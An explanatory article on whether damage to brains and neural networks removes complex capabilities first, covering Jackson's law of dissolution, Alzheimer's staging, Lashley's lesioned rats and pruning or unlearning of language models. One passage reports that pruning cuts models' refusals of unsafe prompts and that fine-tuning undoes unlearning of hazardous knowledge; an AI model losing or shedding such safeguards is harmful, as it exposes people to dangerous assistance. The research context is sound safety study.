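# Do the most complex capabilities fail first when a network is damaged? Evidence from brain lesions, pruning and unlearning

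## What it means for a capability to fail first

A damaged brain or artificial neural network rarely loses all its abilities at once. Some fail after damage that leaves others almost unaffected, and some last until very little works. The order of loss is the sequence in which they fail. In the 1880s the English neurologist John Hughlings Jackson proposed, as a general rule, that damage to the nervous system takes the most complex functions first and the simplest last. The same idea now comes up for large language models, the networks behind chatbots, because engineers damage them on purpose, mostly to make them smaller and sometimes to remove dangerous knowledge.

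Testing whether the most complex capabilities fail first requires a way to measure damage and a definition of "complex". Neither is straightforward, and the definition is harder.

### How a network stores what it has learned

An artificial neural network consists of layers of simple processing units called neurons. Each neuron adds up the signals from the layer before and passes on a result. Every connection between neurons has a strength, a number called its weight. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, training adjusts the weights when the model makes mistakes, so that it makes fewer of them. A language model goes through billions or trillions of examples in this way. When training stops, the weights hold everything the model has learned, and there is no separate list of facts or skills that one could open and edit.

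In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) estimated how much information a model's weights can hold. They trained small models on random strings, which contain no patterns, so a model could do well only by memorizing. The models stored about 3.6 bits per weight, and one with 6.86 million weights held roughly 25 million bits, or 3 megabytes. Storing each weight with 32 bits instead of 16 raised the average capacity only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per weight, so much of a weight's numerical precision seems to carry no memorized information. That helps explain why models still work when their weights are rounded a good deal.

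It is less clear where a network stores any particular fact or skill. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) summarizes earlier work in which researchers traced individual facts to certain layers, and even to certain neurons, and then edited them. Real networks lie somewhere between two extremes. If every skill were spread evenly over all the weights, the location of the damage would not matter. If each skill had its own separate weights, the order of loss would depend only on which weights were damaged.

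### Kinds of damage

A lesion is damage to part of a brain or network, whether from disease, surgery or deliberate change. Four kinds of lesion matter most in language models.

Ablation switches off or deletes single neurons, attention heads (the parts of a layer that pick out which earlier words are relevant to the current one) or entire layers. A neuron that is switched off sends zero to the next layer, whatever its input. Researchers mostly use ablation to find out what a component contributes.

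Pruning sets weights to zero or removes components, usually to save memory and computing time. Some methods pick individual weights across the network, and others follow a fixed pattern. A common pattern keeps two of every four consecutive weights (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026, *The Asymmetric Harms of LLM Compression*). Other methods remove whole neurons or attention heads, and depth pruning removes whole blocks of layers. Removing whole components is physically the same as ablation and differs only in purpose. Most pruning methods try to remove what contributes least to the output, so they do less harm than random deletion of the same size.

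Quantization keeps every weight but stores it with fewer bits. *NIRVANA* (2025), a paper on pruning, gives a reduction from 16 bits to 8 as the typical case. A 16-bit number can take 65,536 values and an 8-bit number only 256, so each weight is rounded to the nearest available value. At 4 bits, only 16 values are left. Quantization therefore causes a small error in nearly every weight, whereas pruning causes a large error in some weights and none in the rest.

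Unlearning changes a trained model so that it loses chosen knowledge or skills and keeps the rest. Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, write the goal of most methods as a sum to make as small as possible:

J = λ_f · L_f + λ_r · L_r + γ · Ω

L_f is small when the model does badly on the material it should forget, and L_r is small when it still does well on the material it should retain. Ω grows as the weights move away from their original values, and the three multipliers set how much each term counts. In the simplest version, the forgetting term reverses ordinary training, so the algorithm adjusts the weights to make the forget examples less likely. The retain examples cover only some of the model's skills, so the others have little protection. The unintended loss of such skills is called collateral loss.

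The word "unlearning" also has a stricter meaning. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, want to reserve it for removing the influence of a specified set of training data, so that the model is nearly indistinguishable from one retrained without those data. By that standard, lowering a model's score on questions about biological or chemical weapons suppresses a capability and should not be called unlearning. Their distinction is sound, but the looser usage is the relevant one for hazardous capabilities (knowledge or skills that could help someone cause serious harm), because nobody could list every document from which a model learned to break into a computer network.

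These methods differ in how widely they spread the damage. Uniform damage affects the whole network, regardless of what each part does. The clearest example is adding random noise to every weight. Local damage affects only some parts, whether they are chosen or hit by accident. Jackson's rule is more likely to hold under uniform damage, because local damage can remove any capability the damaged part supported, simple or complex. *On Simulating Neural Damage in Connectionist Networks* describes patients who, after a brain infection, had great difficulty identifying living things and less difficulty with objects, and two stroke patients with the opposite pattern. No single ranking of living things and objects by complexity could predict both patterns.

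### The damage curve

To find the order in which capabilities fail, researchers test the intact model, then increase the damage in steps and repeat the same tests at each step. The amount of damage, or dose, might be the share of weights set to zero, the number of layers removed or the amount of noise added.

One capability fails before another if it falls to an agreed level, such as half its intact score, at a smaller dose of damage. As the dose increases, a capability's score typically stays flat at first because the intact network has some capacity to spare, then falls, and finally levels off at a floor. For example, one capability might lose half its score when 20% of the weights are removed, and another only at 40%. At 30%, the first would be near its floor while the second would still have more than half its score. At 5% both would score close to their intact levels, and at 80% both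 would be at their floors, so a test at either dose would not show which failed first.

Which capability looks most fragile can depend on how much of the network is removed. In *What Breaks and What Comes Back*, Dhoka, Pandhare and colleagues (2026) removed blocks from Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model with sixteen blocks, and tracked six capabilities. With one block gone, the model kept 35% of its score on mathematical word problems and at least 75% of its score on every other capability. With two gone, mathematics was at 7% and instruction following at 43%, but function calling, which means writing a correctly formed command for another program, had dropped to zero. With four gone, five of the six capabilities were at the level of guessing.

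The curves for mathematics and function calling cross. Mathematics loses half its score first, but anyone who tested only the model with two blocks missing would rank function calling as more fragile. An order of loss measured at only one level of damage may therefore be misleading.

### Five meanings of "complex"

Writers on the order of loss have meant at least five things by a complex capability:

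1. Many steps. Adding four numbers takes more operations than adding two, and each operation can go wrong.
2. Late acquisition. The capability came late in a child's development, or late in a model's training.
3. Specific as opposed to general knowledge. Knowing that a bird is a robin is more specific than knowing that it is an animal.
4. Integration of many parts. The capability needs several others to work together at the same moment.
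5. Plain difficulty. Healthy people, or intact models, often get it wrong.

These are easy to confuse because they often go together, but they don't always. On a family trip to the zoo, someone drives there, adds up four ticket prices in their head and names the zebra for a child. All three are ordinary tasks for a healthy adult. If the driver's brain begins to deteriorate, which ability should we expect to fail first?

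| Meaning of "complex" | First to go | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Many steps | Adding the prices | Each sum needs the result of the one before |
| Late acquisition | Driving | Children learn "zebra" from picture books and addition at school |
| Specific knowledge | Naming the zebra | "Animal" would be the general answer |
| Integration of many parts | Driving | Eyes, hands, feet and judgement of speed work at once |
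| Plain difficulty | Adding the prices | It is where healthy adults slip most often |

Semantic dementia gradually destroys knowledge of what words and things mean. According to *Frontotemporal dementias*, a medical review, patients can typically name a cat, a dog and a horse but not a tiger or a zebra, and may say "animal" instead. *Disorders of representation and control in semantic cognition* reports that their reasoning, problem solving and grammar stay normal or near normal until late in the disease. Whether complex capabilities fail first in these patients therefore depends on the definition of "complex". They do if it means requiring specific knowledge, but not if it means requiring many steps.

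However, a zebra is no more specific an animal than a horse. It is only less familiar to most people, and familiarity has its own effect in this disease. A cleaner comparison uses the same object and varies the level of detail. *Semantic Variant Primary Progressive Aphasia*, a review of treatments for the same disorder, describes a person who can tell that a hummingbird is a living thing but not that it flies and feeds on nectar.

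Difficulty causes the most trouble because it tends to rise with the other four. A problem with more steps is usually harder, and so is a rarer word. If hard tasks fail first only because the intact system could barely do them, we don't need a law about complexity to explain the pattern. A fair test must compare tasks that were about equally secure before the damage, or measure how secure each was and adjust for it.

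### Why raw scores mislead

The score a model falls to when it has lost a capability depends on the kind of test. On a multiple-choice test with four options, it will still get about 25% right by guessing, and it can't stay far below that unless something biases it against the right answers. When the model has to write the answer itself, its score can fall to practically zero. A capability tested with written answers will therefore seem more damaged than one tested with multiple choice, even if the underlying losses are the same.

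The remedy is a chance-corrected score, which counts guessing as zero and the intact model's score as one. Wang and Bagci (2026), in *Language model capabilities fail in a shared, predictable order under compression*, who compared seven kinds of damage in eight language models, use this form:

corrected score = (damaged score − chance) / (intact score − chance)

Dhoka and colleagues tested depth pruning on Qwen2.5-1.5B, another small model, using 300 four-option questions from MMLU, an exam that covers dozens of school and professional subjects. The intact model got 58% right, or about 174 questions. After they removed seven of its 28 blocks, it got about 99 right. Guessing alone would get 75 right, so the intact model beat guessing by 99 questions and the pruned model by 24. After this correction, the pruned model kept 24 / 99, or 24%, of the intact model's score. Without it, the figure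 would be 99 / 174, or 57%.

Its written mathematics score fell to zero in the same operation. After the correction for guessing, knowledge still outlasts mathematics, but by 24 points rather than the 57 in the raw scores. For Llama-3.2-1B, the correction reverses the order. The model keeps 76% of its raw knowledge score and 7% of its mathematics score, but the knowledge figure falls to −5% after correction, below mathematics. This reversal is weak evidence, because the intact model was already so close to guessing on the knowledge questions that −5% amounts to about one question in 300 below chance. But the correction does show that the raw 76% is no evidence of surviving knowledge.

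Dhoka and colleagues ranked the six capabilities by fragility in four model families and measured how well the rankings agreed, on a scale where 1 means identical. Agreement was 0.92 with raw scores and 0.62 with corrected scores. Part of the apparent agreement came from the tests, because knowledge and safety had high floors in every family.

Chance correction does not separate errors in content from errors in format. A written answer can fail because the model no longer produces the required format, even if it could still have picked the right content from a list. After pruning, the Qwen model produced no function calls that a program could read. Its score of zero is accurate, but it does not show whether the model had lost the ability to choose the right function or only the ability to format the call.

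### What hangs on the order

The order of loss matters in practice because some capabilities are dangerous. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, a review of the field, puts open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, 3 to 12 months behind the most capable closed ones. A company that runs a closed model can filter what goes in and out, but a user who downloads the weights can turn the filters off, so there is a strong case for removing hazardous capabilities from the weights themselves. Unlearning does this to some extent, but it also removes some good uses of the same knowledge. Further training can undo it, and even the methods built to resist tampering withstand only several hundred steps.

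If complex skills fail first, crude damage such as pruning or noise might easily remove dangerous expertise, with no need to work out what to forget. Designing a pathogen seems complex in all five senses, but so does designing a vaccine. Even if Jackson's rule were reliable, crude damage would therefore remove much of a model's benign capability along with the hazardous part. If the rule fails, crude damage might spoil useful skills such as mathematics and leave dangerous facts in place.

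Models also learn in training to refuse harmful requests, and damage can weaken this behavior too. In the four model families that Dhoka and colleagues pruned, the intact models refused between 66% and 97% of unsafe prompts, and the pruned models refused between 29% and 51%. The researchers did not check whether the answers that replaced those refusals would have helped someone who meant harm.

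## The law of dissolution, from 1884 to dementia staging

Jackson presented his rule in lectures to the Royal College of Physicians in London, which the British Medical Journal printed in 1884 as *The Croonian Lectures on Evolution and Dissolution of the Nervous System*. Jackson used "evolution" to mean the nervous system's development from lower centres to higher ones. "Dissolution" was the reverse, in which disease breaks the system down, starting with the highest centres. He took both words from the philosopher Herbert Spencer.

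### Jackson's reason was weak organisation

Jackson divided the nervous system into lowest, middle and highest centres. The lowest centres for movement, in the spinal cord and brainstem, each work the muscles of a small region of the body. The middle ones are in what is now called the motor cortex, and the highest are in the frontal lobes. Each level covers the whole body again in richer combinations, so *An introduction to the life and work of John Hughlings Jackson* describes the three levels as representing, re-representing and re-re-representing it.

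The centres become less organised, more complex and more voluntary from the lowest level to the highest. Dissolution follows the reverse order, so the most complex and voluntary functions fail first and the simplest and most automatic fail last. It is never complete in a living patient, because losing the most automatic functions, such as breathing, would be fatal.

A centre can be more complex than another and yet less organised. Jackson illustrated this with two imaginary centres. The first has two sensory and two motor elements, joined so well that signals pass easily from one kind to the other, so it is simple but highly organised. The second has four elements of each kind, but the junctions between them are poor and signals meet resistance. It is twice as complex as the first and only half as well organised.

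The second centre should fail first because its elements are poorly joined. If its eight elements were as well joined as the other centre's four, Jackson's argument would give no reason to expect it to fail early. Jackson thought complexity and weak organisation went together in practice, because the lowest centres are well organised at birth and the highest continue organising throughout life. The law is therefore mainly about how firmly established a function is. Later writers often repeated the claim about complexity without Jackson's reason for it.

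### Uniform damage and the compound order

Jackson's example of uniform damage was alcohol, which reaches every part of the nervous system. But the highest centres fail first, the middle ones resist longer and the lowest resist longest. Jackson remarked that death from drinking would be very common if the centres for breathing and circulation were as delicate as the highest ones.

The levels do not fail one at a time. Jackson proposed a "compound order", using the initials of the highest, middle and lowest centres:

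- First stage: h
- Second stage: h² + m
- Third stage: h³ + m² + l

The powers are shorthand for how severe the loss is. By the time the lowest centres begin to fail, the middle ones have lost a good deal and the highest even more. If performance were plotted against damage, the curve for a higher function would start to fall first and stay below the curves for lower functions until all of them reached their minimum. Curves that cross, like those for mathematics and function calling in the pruned Llama model, would break the rule.

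Alcohol is an imperfect test because a drug can reach all nerve cells without affecting them equally. The highest functions might fail first because their cells are more sensitive to alcohol, and another poison might produce a different order.

### What local damage can reverse

Jackson made a narrower claim about local lesions, which are the most common kind. He argued that damage to one part of the nervous system can reverse only the evolution of what that part represents. Among the functions it represents, voluntary ones should still be lost before automatic ones. Functions that depend on other parts should survive, however complex they are.

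*Evolution and Dissolution*, Popular Science Monthly's reprint of the lectures, contains a worked example. Damage to the internal capsule, a bundle of nerve fibres deep in each half of the brain, causes hemiplegia, or paralysis of one side of the body. In a mild case, the face, arm and leg are partly paralysed. In a more severe case, they are weaker still, and the patient's head and eyes also turn away from the paralysed side. In the gravest cases, the patient loses consciousness and doesn't move at all. Jackson admitted that dividing cases into three degrees was arbitrary.

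Some seizures spread in the same compound way. A fit might begin as a spasm of the thumb and index finger. As it grows, the arm becomes more affected and the spasm spreads to the face, then to the leg. Jackson wrote this as a, then a² + f, then a³ + f² + l.

Hemiplegia also shows that a function may outlast others because it has a backup, whether or not it is simpler or more organised. Jackson supposed that each half of the brain controls mainly the limbs of one side, but that both halves have an almost equal role in controlling muscles that work in pairs on both sides of the body. If so, damage to one half spares the paired muscles partly because the other half also controls them.

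Jackson conceded that he had chosen the cases that illustrated the law most clearly, and he did not claim that all nervous diseases follow it. His lectures therefore explain the law but aren't evidence of how often it holds.

### Ribot, Jakobson and the order of learning

The French psychologist Théodule Ribot had proposed a similar law for memory in 1881. In *The retrogenesis of age-related decline in declarative and procedural memory*, Xie, Fong and colleagues (2023) quote it as "the new perishes before the old, the complex before the simple".

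Ribot's claim that new memories fail before old ones is separate from his claim that complex memories fail before simple ones. If someone forgets today's lunch but can still play chess, which they learned at age eight, that supports the first claim, because the lunch is the newer memory, but contradicts the second, because it is also the simpler one.

In 1941 the linguist Roman Jakobson applied the idea to aphasia, the loss of language after brain damage. He thought that children acquire speech sounds in a regular order, with consonants such as *p* and *t* before *f* and *s*, and that aphasic patients lose them in the reverse order. This was easier to test than Jackson's law, because researchers could rank sounds by when children acquire them instead of judging which are more complex.

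The evidence for language as a whole is mixed. Children learn what words mean before they can build sentences, so if language loss reverses development, patients should lose sentences first. Broca's aphasia roughly fits this prediction, since patients speak in short strings of words with much of the grammar missing. But Xie and colleagues point to dementia patients with the opposite pattern, who could no longer name things but still produced grammatical sentences. The researchers suggest that words and sentences depend on separate systems, and that the order in which such systems develop may be of little use in predicting the order in which they break down.

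Jakobson's original claim was about sounds, so these patients are evidence only against the broader version. The claim about sounds is also hard to test. Aphasic speakers seldom lose a sound outright, and may pronounce it correctly in one word and wrongly in the next, so researchers have to compare error rates. Those rates are hard to interpret because the sounds that children master late are often also the hardest to pronounce.

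### Alzheimer's disease as childhood in reverse

The most detailed modern version of the law concerns Alzheimer's disease. In 1968 Ajuriaguerra and Tissot observed that patients with dementia seemed to go backwards through the stages of intellectual development that Jean Piaget had described in children. In 1999 the psychiatrist Barry Reisberg and colleagues introduced the word "retrogenesis" for the idea that degeneration reverses the order of normal development.

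Reisberg had already devised a scale for tracking the disease, called Functional Assessment Staging (FAST). A clinician uses it to record which everyday activities a patient can still manage, mostly by asking a caregiver. Reisberg's chapter *Alzheimer's Disease*, in a handbook on disability, gives the usual length of each stage. *Retrogenesis theory in Alzheimer's disease* (Rogers and Arango Lasprilla, 2006) lists the same losses beside the ages at which children gain those abilities. The table combines both sources.

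| Stage | What the patient loses | Usual time in stage | When children gain it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Coping with a demanding job | 7 years | 12–18 years |
| 4 | Handling money | 2 years | 8–12 years |
| 5 | Choosing suitable clothes | 18 months | 5–7 years |
| 6a | Dressing | 5 months | 5 years |
| 6b | Washing without help | 5 months | 4 years |
| 6c | Using the toilet without help | 5 months | 4 years |
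| 6d | Bladder control | 4 months | 3–4½ years |
| 6e | Bowel control | 10 months | 2–3 years |
| 7a | All but about six words | 12 months | 15 months |
| 7b | All but one word | 18 months | 1 year |
| 7c | Walking | 12 months | 1 year |
| 7d | Sitting up | 12 months | 6–10 months |
| 7e | Smiling | 18 months | 2–4 months |
| 7f | Holding up the head | 12 months or more | 1–3 months |

The order in which patients lose abilities closely matches the reverse of the order in which children gain them. Rogers and Arango Lasprilla also report that patients take about as long to lose each ability as children take to gain it. This is roughly right over the whole course, since stage 7f begins about 19 years after stage 3, but not near the end. Patients typically lose the ability to hold up their heads three and a half years after losing the ability to walk, whereas babies progress from holding up their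 heads to walking in less than a year.

Newborns' sucking and grasping reflexes, which disappear in the first few years of life, also appear to return in dementia. Rogers and Arango Lasprilla describe a study in which Franssen and colleagues found such reflexes in fewer than 5% of patients at stages 4 and 5, but in 85% at stages 7a and 7b and 97% at 7c and 7d. Jackson explained this kind of change by arguing that higher centres suppress lower ones, so losing the higher centres releases behaviour that was there all along, without any return to infancy.

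### How much of the sequence is built in

In *Functional assessment staging (FAST) in Alzheimer's disease* (1992), Sclan and Reisberg examined whether patients lose the activities in this order. They calculated a coefficient of scalability, which would be 1 if a patient's stage always predicted which abilities were gone. Values above 0.6 conventionally indicate a cumulative scale. They obtained 0.9827, according to *Functional Assessment Staging Test (FAST)*, a summary of the scale's properties.

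That is very high, but some of the order was inevitable. Nobody can be down to one word without first being down to six, and a person who can't sit up can't walk. Likewise, a baby has to sit before walking and know one word before knowing six. When one ability requires another, a child must gain the required one first, and a patient who loses the required one also loses the ability that depends on it. These dependencies make the order of loss mirror the order of development even if complex functions are not inherently more vulnerable to damage.

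Comparisons between abilities that do not depend on each other in this way are more informative. For example, patients lose bladder control before bowel control, and speech before walking. Both orders still fit the law of dissolution.

A table of stages alone will make patients' decline look more orderly than it is, because the usual way of assigning a stage hides some exceptions. *Functional Assessment Staging FAST Scale* (Reisberg, 2008) defines the stage as the highest consecutive level of disability. Someone who can't walk and needs help with money, choosing clothes and dressing, but who washes without help, would be at stage 6a. The clinician notes the walking problem separately without changing the stage, which makes sense for planning care.

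Diagnosis can have a similar effect. Reisberg's chapter recommends using the typical sequence of losses to tell Alzheimer's disease from other causes of dementia. An atypical order is a good reason to look for another illness, but if patients who show one receive a different diagnosis, those still diagnosed with Alzheimer's will tend to follow the sequence.

### Comparisons with children

A better test gives patients and children the same tasks, as Rubial-Álvarez, de Sola and colleagues (2012) did with 181 children aged 4 to 12 and 148 adults. Some of the adults were healthy, and the rest had conditions ranging from mild cognitive impairment to moderately severe Alzheimer's disease. Scores rose with age in the children and fell with the severity of dementia in the adults, which the researchers took as support for retrogenesis.

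But total scores are a weak test of order. Almost any task that young children find hard will also be hard for someone with dementia, so children's scores will rise as they grow and patients' scores will fall as the disease progresses, whichever skill goes first. The study's findings on order were less favourable. The children acquired basic activities, such as dressing, and instrumental ones, such as handling money, at the same time, whereas patients with Alzheimer's disease usually lose the instrumental activities first.

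de Mello, Abrisqueta-Gomez and colleagues (2008), in *Involution of categorical thinking processes in Alzheimer's disease*, looked more closely at how patients think. They gave 30 picture cards to ten patients with mild Alzheimer's disease, nine with moderate disease and thirty children, ten each at the ages of 7, 10 and 14. Everyone sorted the cards into groups and explained the choices. Some explanations named a category, such as "they are animals". Others told a small story, for example that the cat goes with the bed because it sleeps there.

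The 7-year-olds and the patients with moderate disease told stories about 70% of the time. The older children and the patients with mild disease did so only about 25% of the time, and named a category in about 60% of their explanations. Retrogenesis would predict this pattern, but each group had only nine or ten people, so finding no difference between two groups is not strong evidence that they are the same.

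The results were different when the researchers asked everyone to recall the pictures. The patients with moderate disease did worse than all three groups of children on every recall test. Even the patients with mild disease, who sorted like 10- and 14-year-olds, remembered fewer pictures after a delay than the 7-year-olds. No single developmental age describes such a patient, because the disease had damaged memory much more than the ability to form categories.

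Saraiva, Becker and colleagues (2025), in *Electroencephalogram features support the retrogenesis hypothesis of Alzheimer's disease*, trained a statistical model on electrical recordings from the scalps of 510 older adults to predict their scores on the Mini-Mental State Examination, a 30-point screening test for dementia. The average error was 2.53 points. When they applied the model to recordings from 696 children, the predicted scores rose with age, with a correlation of 0.73. Some features of brain activity therefore change in opposite directions in childhood and in dementia. But the study did not measure which skills the patients lost first, so it does not test the order of loss.

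Xie and colleagues tested the order directly, but in healthy ageing. They compared 28 adults aged 19 to 30 with 27 aged 65 to 76 on declarative memory, which is memory for facts and events, and procedural memory, which is memory for skills. In the declarative test, participants had to recognize pictures they had seen earlier. In the procedural test, they pressed buttons that followed a hidden repeating pattern, and the researchers checked whether they slowed down when the pattern stopped. Procedural memory matures earlier in children, so under retrogenesis it should last longer.

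The older adults did worse on both picture recognition and the button task, and procedural memory seemed to suffer more. A day later they could still recognize pictures better than chance, but they no longer slowed down when the button pattern stopped. This goes against retrogenesis, though not decisively. The two tasks are scored on different scales, and the researchers acknowledge that their comparison is indirect.

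The older adults recognized drawings of real objects, which they had known for decades, better than drawings of made-up ones. The researchers interpreted this as retrogenesis within declarative memory, but the young adults showed the same difference, as do children. Real objects are easier to remember, and they have names. The fairer measure is the older adults' score as a percentage of the young adults'. After ten minutes, it was 65% for real objects and 60% for made-up ones. After a day, it was 46% and 52%, so the familiar items had no consistent advantage.

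### Where the disease strikes

A simpler explanation for much of the sequence in Alzheimer's disease is the path the damage takes. Rogers and Arango Lasprilla describe it as beginning in the entorhinal cortex, next to the hippocampus. It then reaches the hippocampus, which the brain needs to form new memories, and later spreads through the cerebral cortex. In Jackson's terms, this is local damage that moves. Patients forget recent events early because the disease reaches the hippocampus early. This path also explains why de Mello and colleagues' patients sorted pictures like teenagers but remembered them worse than 7-year-olds did.

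Defenders of retrogenesis reply that Alzheimer's disease spreads through the brain in the reverse order of development. Pini, Margoni and colleagues (2026), in *Developmental brain programmes and biomarker activation in Alzheimer's disease*, argue that the disease tends to affect regions that mature late. Rogers and Arango Lasprilla cite evidence that the areas most vulnerable to it are the last to acquire myelin, the fatty insulation around nerve fibres. If this is right, the resemblance to childhood is not a coincidence. However, it would depend on which cells Alzheimer's disease attacks, so it would give no reason to expect the same order from other kinds of damage.

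In other diseases, including semantic dementia, patients lose abilities in other orders. In normal-pressure hydrocephalus, fluid builds up in the cavities of the brain. According to Reisberg's chapter, patients commonly have trouble walking first, then lose bladder control, and only later have trouble thinking. Children learn to walk at about one and control their bladders at three or four, so these patients lose the two abilities in roughly the order they gained them.

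Even in Alzheimer's disease, movement problems can appear early. Reisberg's chapter reports that people with mild cognitive impairment, the stage before dementia, already tap their feet more slowly than healthy people of the same age and do worse at walking heel to toe. *Patterns of cognitive and motor decline in Alzheimer's Disease (AD) and ageing* (2026) compared 94 patients with 333 healthy older adults and found that abnormal muscle stiffness could be present from the first phases of the disease. Neither finding overturns the FAST sequence, because heel-to-toe walking is harder than ordinary walking and stiffness isn't a skill. But they suggest that the sequence looks tidy partly because it records only whether someone can walk, not how well.

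### Practice as a rival explanation

Skills that people learn early are usually the ones they have used most. By the age of 75, someone may have walked every day for 74 years and filled in a tax return about fifty times. If they lose the ability to fill in a tax return before the ability to walk, that order is predicted equally by how complex the skill is, how late they learned it and how little they have practised it.

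In Reisberg's description of moderate Alzheimer's disease, patients forget their grandchildren's names but generally still know those of their spouse and children. Later they may occasionally forget their spouse's name, but they almost always remember their own. Complexity doesn't explain this order, because names hardly differ in complexity. Age of learning explains part of it, but length of use may also matter, since a person who married at 25 and had children at 30 has used the spouse's name for decades longer than any grandchild's.

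Evidence from bilingual patients could separate the two explanations. Reisberg's chapter notes that patients who learned a second language as adults sometimes revert to the language of their childhood. If this happened to people who had spoken only the second language for fifty years, practice alone could not explain it. A proper test would need a record of how much each patient had used each language, and when.

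The role of practice is much less of a problem for Jackson than for people who think the law is about complexity. In Jackson's model, a function resists damage when signals pass easily through its connections, and practice is an obvious way to make them pass more easily. A complicated skill rehearsed for decades could therefore outlast a simple one learned last week. This is hard to check in patients, because no one can choose the place and size of their lesions or control what they practised before, but experimenters can do both with laboratory animals.

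## Lashley's rats and the first controlled tests, 1929 to 1933

The American psychologist Karl Lashley destroyed part of the cortex, the outer layer of the brain, in rats. After each rat recovered, he counted the errors it made while learning a maze. Later he reconstructed the lesion from thin slices of the brain and measured it as a percentage of the whole cortex. According to Tizard, in *Theories of Brain Localization from Flourens to Lashley*, most earlier physiologists had not recorded how many animals they used or exactly how much tissue they removed.

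### The 1929 result

In *Brain Mechanisms and Intelligence*, Lashley compared three mazes with one, three and eight blind alleys. Lashley and Wiley summarised the results four years later in *Studies of Cerebral Function in Learning*. If the easiest maze is given a difficulty of 1 within each group, the three mazes had difficulties of 1, 2.2 and 6.5 for normal rats and 1, 3.5 and 20.6 for rats with lesions. The factor by which damage slowed learning was therefore about three times as large in the hardest maze as in the easiest.

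Lesion size also predicted performance best in the hardest maze. Its correlation with the number of errors was 0.86 in the maze with eight blind alleys, 0.65 with three and 0.30 with one.

Lashley drew two principles from the maze experiments. Mass action means that the speed and accuracy of learning depend on how much cortex remains. Equipotentiality means that the parts of the cortex are interchangeable for the task, so the location of the lesion makes no difference. If both hold, a local lesion has the same effect as uniform damage of the same total size. Lashley applied the principles only to more complex habits.

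These results seemed to support Jackson's law, but the comparison had two weaknesses. The mazes differed in plan as well as in the number of blind alleys, so nobody could tell which had caused the extra trouble. Every rat also learned all three mazes, starting with the hardest, so its errors on that one would have included any that came from being new to mazes.

### Four mazes made of the same parts

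For their 1933 experiment, Lashley and Wiley built a maze with 16 blind alleys and closed off sections to make mazes with 12, 8 and 4. The correct path alternated between right and left throughout, so a longer maze only added more turns in the same pattern. This design isolates the first of the five meanings of "complex", the number of steps.

Each rat learned just one of the four mazes, so practice in one could not affect its score in another. The experiment used 127 rats with lesions and 60 normal ones. To make the groups comparable, the researchers operated on at least four rats at a time, tried to give them all the same lesion, and then divided them among the mazes.

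Each rat made one run on the first day and five a day after that. Training stopped when it had made ten perfect runs in a row, or after 150 runs. Electrical contacts in the floor recorded the errors, so the experimenters' expectations could not affect the count. Lashley and Wiley ignored errors on the first run, because the rat had not yet had a chance to connect the maze with food.

| Blind alleys | Average errors, normal rats | Average errors, lesioned rats | Lesioned ÷ normal |
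|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 22 | 247 | 11.2 |
| 8 | 67 | 921 | 13.8 |
| 12 | 86 | 1,039 | 12.1 |
| 16 | 121 | 1,383 | 11.4 |

From the shortest maze to the longest, the ratios of difficulty were about 1 to 3 to 4 to 5.5 for the normal rats and 1 to 3.7 to 4.2 to 5.6 for the lesioned ones. Damage made every maze much harder, but it did not make the long mazes disproportionately hard. The correlation between lesion size and errors fell as the mazes got longer, the opposite of the 1929 result. It was 0.80 in the two shortest mazes, 0.70 in the third and 0.60 in the longest.

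Lashley and Wiley said they had failed to confirm the 1929 finding. They limited their new conclusion to mazes made harder by repeating identical elements, and left open what happens when tasks differ in kind. They could not determine why the two experiments gave different results. Possible reasons were the order of training, the different plans of the 1929 mazes, and the size of the lesions. Much of the trouble with the hardest maze in 1929 came from rats that had lost more than half their cortex, and the new experiment had few such rats.

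### How errors grew with the size of the lesion

Because the experiment used separate groups, one group might have been better at mazes than another. As a check, nearly all the rats then learned a fifth maze, which had eight blind alleys and a different layout. Lesioned rats that had started on the two longer mazes averaged 282 and 266 errors in the fifth, while those that had started on the two shorter ones averaged 334 and 451. Longer practice may explain part of these gaps, which are small compared with the differences between the four main mazes.

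The fifth maze also gave Lashley and Wiley enough rats to fit a curve:

E = 38.39 · e^(0.0698 · L)

E is the number of errors and L is the percentage of cortex destroyed. The curve gives about 155 errors (38.39 × 4.04) for a rat that has lost 20% of its cortex and about 626 (38.39 × 16.3) for one that has lost 40%. Errors double with roughly every ten percentage points of damage.

Lashley and Wiley found no threshold below which lesions did little harm, although earlier studies had suggested one at 15 or 20% of the cortex. Even rats that had lost less than 10% made about 50% more errors than normal rats. But the curve describes averages, and individual rats differed widely from them. In the shortest maze, two rats had each lost about 25% of their cortex, but one made 38 errors and the other made 367. The researchers could not explain such differences by the location or depth of the lesions.

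With so much variation, a few animals can dominate an average. One rat that had lost half its cortex made 12,818 errors in the longest maze, more than a quarter of the total for its group of 34. Without that rat, the last of the four ratios falls from 5.6 to 4.2. Medians calculated from the individual records are less sensitive to extreme cases, and they look more like the 1929 result. The median ratios are 1 to 4.2 to 7.1 to 7.1 for the lesioned rats and 1 to 4.3 to 4.5 to 5.1 for the normal ones.

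However, the rats in the shortest maze had slightly smaller lesions, averaging 21% of the cortex against about 25% in the other groups. On the fitted curve, four extra percentage points of damage add about a third to the errors. Adjusting for this lowers both figures of 7.1 to between 5 and 5.4, not far from the normal rats' figures. The adjustment is rough, because the curve comes from another maze, but the medians give little reason to reject Lashley and Wiley's conclusion.

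The researchers may also have biased the results by discarding rats that never reached the food. Most of these rats had large lesions, and more of them were lost from the longer mazes, which could have made those mazes look too easy. To check, the researchers recalculated the ratios using only rats with less than 40% damage and got 1 to 3.0 to 4.6 to 6.2. The lesioned rats now did slightly worse than normal rats in the two longest mazes, but the gap was too small to count as a real difference.

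### Counting errors or counting perfect runs

The conclusion also depends on how one scores the task. Suppose a task consists of separate steps, and damage lowers the chance of getting each step right from 0.99 to 0.95. The chance of completing ten steps without a mistake is the chance for one step raised to the tenth power.

| | One step | Ten steps |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a perfect result, intact | 0.99 | 0.90 |
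| Chance of a perfect result, damaged | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| Expected errors, intact | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| Expected errors, damaged | 0.05 | 0.50 |

Damage multiplies the expected errors by five in both tasks, and the long task has ten times as many errors as the short one before and after damage. The long task still seems far more fragile when scored by the share of perfect results, which falls by 30 percentage points for the long task and 4 for the short one. Dividing by the intact score does not remove the difference, since the short task keeps 96% of its score and the long one only 66%.

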